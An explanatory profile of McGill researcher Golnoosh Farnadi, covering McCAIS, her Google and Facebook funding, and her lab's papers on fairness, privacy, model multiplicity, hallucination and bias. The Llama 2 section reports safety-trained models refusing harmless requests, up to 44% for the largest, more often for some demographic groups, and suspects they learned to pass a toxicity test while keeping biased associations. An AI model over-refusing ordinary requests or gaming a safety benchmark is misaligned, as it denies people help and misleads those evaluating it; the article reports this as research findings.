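In December 2023, Farnadi helped launch the McGill Collaborative for AI and Society (McCAIS). It brings together people across the university who work on AI and often do not know of one another. McGill Reporter's *McGill launches Collaborative for AI and Society* traces it to a six-month study by McGill's data science institute, which hosts it. Farnadi was at first the only co-director. Samira Rahimi, who develops AI tools for primary health care, later became the second.

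McCAIS funds research through two programs, one for professors and one for students, as McCabe (2025) explains in *An ecosystem for AI collaboration*. The professors' 2024 projects included a crop sprayer meant to waste less herbicide and software to register and triage emergency patients, which would send less urgent cases to a family doctor or pharmacist. Funded students must have supervisors from two different departments or faculties. BMO, a Canadian bank, pays for the student awards through a gift that dates from 2021, before McCAIS existed.

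Farnadi told McCabe that responsible AI research has often lacked "in-depth knowledge about application domains", so developers build a technical solution without understanding how people will use it. Her own kidney lotteries are an example, because they took no account of medical urgency.

McCAIS was also preparing ethics modules for existing undergraduate courses. A software engineering student, for instance, would study ethical questions in a software engineering class instead of a separate ethics course. Computer scientists were working on the modules with philosophers, engineers and specialists in business ethics.

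Farnadi stopped being co-director in 2026. In January, McGill University's *McCAIS Leadership Group* still listed Elsa Vasseur, an animal scientist, as an ordinary member. By 24 November, McGill's *McCAIS Co-Directors* listed Rahimi and Vasseur as co-directors and Farnadi as a member of the leadership group. McGill gives no reason for the change, which may be a routine rotation. Biographies that call her co-director, including the one on her own site in December 2025, are now out of date on this point.

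### Google, Facebook and research on their systems

Farnadi is also a visiting faculty researcher at Google. Mila still listed the post in October 2026, but neither Mila nor Farnadi's short biography gives her start date or team. The earliest dated evidence of the post is from June 2024, when *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, listed her affiliation as Google Research in Montreal and included her Google email address (Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh, 2024). The paper did not mention McGill, although she was already a professor there.

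Her funding from technology companies goes back further, to her first year at HEC.

| Award | Year | What the company was looking for | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research Scholar Program | 2021 | Work by new professors in many areas of computer science | None in the announcement |
| Facebook Privacy Enhancing Technologies | 2021 | Ways to expose less personal data | About $100,000 |
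| Google Research Excellence Award | 2022 | Not known | Not known |
| Google Award for Inclusion Research | 2023 | Computing research for historically marginalized groups | Not known |

The first award funded "Addressing Algorithmic Fairness in Decision-focused Deep Learning", one of 77 projects that Google supported that year, according to Saei (2021) in *Announcing the 2021 Research Scholar Program Recipients*. Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the resulting decisions, not only on the accuracy of its predictions. The project continued her postdoctoral work on the gap between fair predictions and fair decisions. Mila's *Golnoosh Farnadi receives Google AI 2021 Research Scholar Award* adds that she wanted algorithms with fairness guarantees and called the plan "ambitious".

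In its *2021 Privacy Enhancing Technologies request for proposals*, Facebook asked for methods that would limit data exposure while supporting products such as advertising and messaging. It expected to make between five and eight awards and made ten. Farnadi had a relevant background, since her doctoral research had shown what software could infer from Facebook profiles.

Sources differ on the two later Google awards. *Honors and Awards* lists the Research Excellence Award in 2022 and the inclusion award in 2023, while CIFAR's profile lists a single "Google Excellence Award" in 2023, which may combine the two. Sources also differ on when the group Women in AI Ethics named Farnadi one of its Rising Stars. Her short biography, CIFAR and New America all give 2021, while her awards page gives 2022. The majority may be right, but these biographies could easily share a common text, so their agreement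 is weaker evidence than that of three independent sources.

These ties matter because Farnadi studies discrimination and privacy failures in machine learning, which Google and Facebook use in their products. A researcher who works partly for such a company might avoid a project that would embarrass it, or might need its permission to publish. This can happen without bad faith, since anyone who hopes for another grant or wants to keep access to a company's models has a reason to avoid such projects.

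There are also good reasons for a fairness researcher to work at a company. University labs can rarely afford to train the largest models, and outsiders often cannot inspect a company's training data or see how its systems work. A post inside the company may provide some of that access, and it gives the researcher a chance to get problems fixed before a product reaches the public. Company grants also pay for students. Saei (2020), in *Announcing the Recipients of the 2020 Award for Inclusion Research*, describes that program as a way for professors and Google researchers to work together. Whether that is desirable depends on how much independence the professors keep.

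The 2024 paper is some evidence that they keep a fair amount. It concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and Google is a leading developer of them. Farnadi and her co-authors argued that such models may leave marginalized communities with less accurate, less private and less safe systems. So Google's researchers could publish criticism of the kind of technology Google makes. But criticism of a whole class of models damages a company less than an audit of one of its own products would, and readers can't tell from a published paper which projects nobody started.

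Facebook's terms are easier to assess because the company published them. It paid the recipient's university an unrestricted gift, which should leave the researcher free once the money arrives. The company exercised its control earlier, when it chose the topics and winners at its "sole discretion". The gift was also modest, at roughly $100,000, or about a tenth of the value of Farnadi's first CIFAR chair before adjusting for the difference between US and Canadian dollars. The Google awards cannot be compared in this way without their amounts.

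Negar Rostamzadeh, who co-wrote the 2024 paper while at Google Research, co-supervises a master's student in Farnadi's lab. Farnadi's relationship with Google therefore extends beyond her own research time, though such co-supervision is normal in academia and no sign of interference.

Google and Farnadi do not appear to have published the terms of her visiting post, which mostly determine whether any of this should worry a reader of her papers. Her pay and hours would be useful to know, but it matters more whether Google can review or block a paper, and whether any such power covers only her work at the company or also her students' work at McGill.

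## Research and public positions since 2021

As a professor, Farnadi has continued to work on fairness and has also studied privacy, predictive multiplicity and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She is the last author of each main paper below, the usual position for the head of a lab.

### Fair rankings without a central record of tastes

A bank cannot compare its approval rates for women and men without knowing applicants' gender. Measuring unfairness therefore requires collecting personal data, which could be leaked or misused. In 2022 Farnadi co-wrote two papers on this conflict, both listed on dblp, including one on a software library for auditing fairness privately. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (Sun, Pentyala and colleagues, 2023) addresses a case where the sensitive data are people's tastes. Martine De Cock, one of Farnadi's doctoral supervisors,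 was a co-author.

Shops and streaming services rank items by how relevant they expect each one to be to a user, and users mostly look at the top of the list. The paper assumes that each position gets half the attention of the one above it. Suppose two songs are almost equally relevant to each of 100 listeners, with 51% and 49% of the total relevance. If the first song is always on top, it gets two thirds of the attention. The measure of unfairness is

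unfairness = Σ |A − R|

where A is the attention an item has received from all users, R is its relevance to all users, and the sum runs over the items. Here it comes to about 31. If 53 listeners see the first song on top and 47 see the second, attention matches relevance and the unfairness is zero.

An existing method reduces this sum by reranking the users' lists one after another, while keeping each list's quality at or above a set share of the original (80% in the experiments). But it requires a central server with access to everyone's preferences. Sun and colleagues noticed that a user's own device already has everything it needs to rerank that user's list except the running total of A − R for each item, which depends on the users who came before.

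The team uses secure multi-party computation to keep these totals on servers that cannot read them. In a toy version, a device hides the number 37 by sending 82 to one server and 55 to another. The servers keep only the last two digits of any sum, so these shares, which add up to 137, stand for 37. Neither share reveals anything alone. If another device splits 20 into 91 and 29, the first server adds 82 and 91 to get 73, and the second adds 55 and 29 to get 84. Those results combine to 57, the correct total.

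The totals themselves can still give people away. The second user in the sequence would receive a total based on one person's data. The servers therefore add random noise before releasing anything, to achieve differential privacy:

P(F(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(F(D′) ∈ S)

F is the noisy calculation, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. When ε is small, a result is about as likely with a person's data as without it, so the result reveals little about that person. The probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

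The experiments used ratings of music, books and films, with 100 items per list and between 3,000 and 6,040 users. Sun and colleagues reported that fairness still improved with privacy added, though less as ε got smaller. List quality stayed above the 80% floor. Privacy added less than five seconds per user with two servers and less than one second with three.

The noise is a bigger problem than the paper suggests. The method divides ε over every number the servers release, which for 3,000 users and 100 items is 300,000 numbers. At ε = 1 the average noise is 300,000, while no item's true total can exceed 3,000. Any gain in fairness at that setting probably comes from shuffling the lists, since even a random order spreads attention. A tighter calculation would help, because one user's attention and relevance each add up to 1 across all the items, but the average noise at ε = 1 would still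 be about 6,000. At ε = 100,000, the highest value tested, the average noise is only 3, but the mathematical guarantee provides no meaningful privacy. The secret sharing works at every setting, provided the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares.

### When equally good models disagree

Suppose two models each predict correctly for 90 of 100 loan applicants. They agree about everyone if they make the same ten mistakes, but if their mistakes do not overlap, they disagree about 20 people, and whether those people get a loan depends on which model the bank happened to pick. With ten such models, all 100 applicants could face conflicting predictions.

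Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025), in *Data as a Lever*, studied how data preparation affects multiplicity, which they measure as the share of people about whom at least two good models disagree. They count a model as good if its error on the training data is below a threshold. In their example, a developer predicts income from records with missing values, and the share ranges from 14% to 24% depending on how the developer fills the gaps.

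They compared two datasets that differ in a single record, where every good model makes at least as large an error on one version of the record as on the other. They proved that any model that passes the threshold on the dataset with the harder version also passes on the easier one, so the harder dataset has the same good models or fewer, and no more disagreement among them. For example, if the threshold is ten mistakes and the harder version causes a model to make an eleventh, that model no longer counts as good.

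Earlier research found more multiplicity in noisier problems. The results differ because Ganesh and colleagues hold the threshold fixed, arguing that the standard for a good model should not depend on how somebody cleaned the data. This is reasonable if a bank has decided in advance how many errors it will tolerate. But many developers take the best models they can get, and if harder data led them to accept more errors, the effect could disappear or reverse.

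For datasets that differ in many records, the proof works only if one version is harder at every changed record. Otherwise the claim is a conjecture, which the team tested by choosing which people's records to label and by filling in missing values. In the labeling experiments on income data, harder datasets tended to have less multiplicity. The average rank correlations were between −0.44 and −0.84 for logistic regression, a simple model, but only between −0.01 and −0.41 for random forests. The random forest results also varied so much between runs that the relationship is weak evidence for any single dataset.

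The team also developed methods that raise or lower multiplicity with little change in accuracy. To lower it, their software fills each missing value with whichever standard estimate leaves a model least confident. This is an odd way to choose a value, since the developer picks it for its effect on later models rather than because it is most likely to be true.

Whether a developer should want more or less multiplicity depends on the setting. If every bank uses the same model, a person wrongly rejected by one bank will be rejected by all of them, and some variety would give them another chance. If one agency makes a factual decision, people will reasonably expect a consistent answer. The paper warns that a bad choice could lead to the systematic rejection of up to 10% of the population, but that is an upper limit, because models that stop disagreeing about someone may all approve them.

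Farnadi and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo have a grant to apply the idea to generative models. CIFAR lists their project, "AI Auditing through Exploration of Model Multiplicity", among its 2024 Catalyst Grants but does not give an exact date or amount. The project studies how users' prompts personalize a model's behavior and how to audit all the behaviors that one model can show. An auditor who tries only one style of prompt could miss discrimination that other users experience.

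### Safety training and unequal service

One early audit of this kind examined Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Meta had trained the chat versions to avoid toxic output and reported a toxicity rate of 0% on ToxiGen, a standard test. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) suspected that the models had learned to pass the test but kept the underlying associations.

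The researchers took stereotypes from ToxiGen and wrote harmless sentences that touched on them, such as one about a person getting on a plane. They varied only the name, using names associated with ten demographic groups and with white Americans. They ran the 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models and labeled the 21,504 outputs by hand.

| Output | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
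|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal | 0% | 19% | 17% | 35% |
| Refusal with a harmful explanation | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% |

Safety training had nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the largest model now refused 44% of these harmless requests. Asked to complete a sentence about Mohammed signing up his kids for an activity, it declined and warned against promoting violence, while for John it suggested an art class. A toxicity classifier rated every output as non-toxic, presumably because the refusals were polite.

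Chehbouni and colleagues found that refusals were more common for some groups than others, so the safeguards served those groups worse. The team built its prompts around stereotypes, so the refusal rates do not describe ordinary use, and Llama 2 is now several generations old. The finding that a safety score can hide discrimination is more durable. A 2025 follow-up, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a widely used set of human feedback published by Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude. According to its abstract, flaws in that dataset can also make models' safety behavior differ between groups.

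### Training against inconsistent answers

Language models also produce false statements, known as hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detox*, Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues (2024) focused on cases where a model gives different answers to the same or similar questions. The paper appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The team first looked at saved copies, or checkpoints, of models at 20 stages of training. Scores on hallucination tests kept going up and down even after the ordinary training error had settled, and beyond a certain size, larger models were not much better. The team then looked for the parts of a model that were still changing. A model represents a sentence internally as a long list of numbers. For each position in the list, they calculated

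V = Var(e) · Σ |eₜ − eₜ₋₁|

where eₜ is the number at checkpoint t, Var(e) is its variance, and the sum covers recent checkpoints. Their method, Sensitivity Dropout, switches off the 20% of positions with the highest V for the next three checkpoints, then recalculates. The model has to learn without relying on its least stable parts.

On Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on Wikipedia text, the method raised FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy, from 0.39 to 0.44, and from 0.40 to 0.50 when the model could also look up documents. It increased training time from 55 to 61 minutes. It made no difference on HaluEval, another hallucination test.

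The results do not support the abstract's claim of better factual accuracy on Wikipedia, medical, legal and coding material with no effect on other tasks. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues ran FactScore and HaluEval only on the models trained on Wikipedia text. After medical training, the model scored 0.42 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 0.64 after normal training. After coding training, it scored 0.69 on a test of common sense, compared with 0.40 after normal training. Consistency is also an imperfect target, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

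### Step-by-step prompting and gender bias

Asking a language model to think step by step often improves its answers to hard questions. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested whether it also reduces gender bias. They gave five open models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. Each question had a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical option and an option such as "cannot be determined", which was always correct.

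The table shows how often each model chose the correct option, first with ordinary prompting and then with step-by-step prompting.

| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% | 46% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 74% |
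| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 100% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ 32B | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% | 78% → 77% |

Step-by-step prompting helped Llama and Mistral, sometimes a lot, but it often worsened the results of the Qwen models and QwQ, a model trained specifically for reasoning. On StereoSet, QwQ chose the correct option equally often with or without such prompting, but its measured preference for stereotypes over anti-stereotypes doubled with it, from 0.35 to 0.70 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

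Pearman and colleagues then examined the internals of the three Qwen-family models. Some components attended more to stereotypical words when the model was about to give a stereotypical answer, and step-by-step prompting made that attention more balanced. But a small classifier could usually still predict from the model's internal state whether the answer would be stereotypical. The team concluded that the prompt had changed the model only superficially. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model has to recognize a stereotype to avoid it, and the classifier may partly have detected this recognition.

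They also argued that models did well on BBQ because they had seen it in training. Text from another version of BBQ turned up word for word in some of the models' reasoning, which is good evidence. They also argued from SocioEconomicQA, a 2024 dataset from Farnadi's own lab that was supposed to be the unfamiliar test, because explicitly biased statements appeared only there. This argument is weaker, since with ordinary prompting all three Qwen-family models did better on SocioEconomicQA than on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, which are years older. The five models are also small by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to the leading systems.

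### Human oversight, auditors and regulation

In November 2021 Farnadi told Davidson that any system that uses AI to make decisions needs a human who can overturn unfair ones. She said AI alone should not decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. In 2023 she told Mila that models should serve only as "a helper or observer" and should not make decisions unsupervised.

People tend to go along with what a machine recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it affects experts as well as novices. In her 2021 interview, Farnadi said that overseers must know what biases a system might have and must not trust it implicitly. She added in the 2023 interview that blind trust can lead to discrimination even after someone has corrected the model.

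Human oversight can also add errors when reviewers overturn correct recommendations. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If a reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, this fixes 30 errors but creates 45, raising the total to 115. Reviewers help most when they have information that the model doesn't, such as how urgently a kidney patient needs a transplant.

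Human reviewers also have trouble noticing discrimination because they see one case at a time. Farnadi suggested that a human in the loop might have prevented the failure of Amazon's recruitment tool, which rated women lower after being trained on ten years of mostly male résumés. But a recruiter reading the tool's shortlist would not see the women it had left out. Someone comparing the scores of all male and female applicants would quickly notice the problem.

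This argument better supports another of her 2021 proposals, that auditors work with companies to detect and reduce bias. She noted that many companies refuse to share their data or algorithms because a researcher might find discrimination, and she hoped for more regulation. The two proposals depend on each other. An auditor whom a company chooses and can replace has a reason to be lenient, and a company with something to hide may not invite one at all. A law could require companies to give auditors access, and private auditing methods like those in her 2022 work could remove part of the excuse for refusing.

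Farnadi said in 2021 that legal definitions of fairness are hard to turn into mathematics, and in 2023 she said that work on bias should focus on areas where anti-discrimination laws already exist. She also questioned whether some tools, such as facial recognition, should be used at all, even with representative data.

### Bigger models

Farnadi told Mila in 2023 that "we have to break the trend of bigger and bigger models". She argued that the trend creates a monopoly and that the resulting models work best for one community, because most of their training data comes from North America. She preferred a less centralized approach with local data, which would let smaller groups contribute.

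She has a good point about power, since few organizations can afford to train the largest models. But who controls a model depends only partly on its size. Meta paid to train Llama, and Farnadi's students could then download, test and retrain it.

The claim about serving one community is harder to accept as a general argument against large models. Many languages have too little written text to train a good model on that text alone. A large multilingual model can apply some of what it learns from English or Spanish to these languages, so their speakers might be worse off with only a small local model. With the large model, they might still get worse service than English speakers and have no say in how it handles their language. Local data can help with these problems whatever the model's size, for example when a community adapts a large open model to its own needs.

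Her lab's results give her position some support. The largest Llama 2 model refused the largest number of harmless requests, and the larger Qwen model was often more stereotyped than the smaller one. But those studies tested English prompts on a few models, so they provide little evidence about other languages. They show that increasing a model's size does not eliminate bias, but they do not show that it causes bias.

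### AI safety and the five-year hope

The latest dated interviews Farnadi lists in *Interviews & Media* are from 2023, but the list is incomplete, since she also spoke to McCabe about responsible AI in 2025. Her more recent views are easier to see in her work. In *Elsa Vasseur appointed McCAIS Co-Director*, from October 2026, McGill University credits Farnadi with leading the work on ethics modules for computer science classes.

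Several of her 2025 papers are about AI safety, meaning making current models behave as intended. Besides the audit of Anthropic's data, she co-wrote a paper on predicting the side effects of retraining a model. Removing dangerous biology from a model, for example, may also make it worse at chemistry. The method compares the model's internal workings before and after retraining, and according to the abstract it predicted side effects with up to 95% accuracy. Farnadi does not appear to have taken a public position on more extreme risks, such as AI escaping human control or causing human extinction.

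In the 2021 interview she said she might not live to see an equitable society, but believed that within five years "I can actually solve some of these issues". The five years ended in November 2026. She did not specify which issues, so it is hard to judge whether she was right. Her group has produced methods that reduce particular kinds of unfairness in experiments, which is enough to fulfill the prediction on a generous reading. But the interview was about discrimination by systems in use, such as hiring tools and facial recognition, and none of the papers above shows that her methods made a deployed system fairer.
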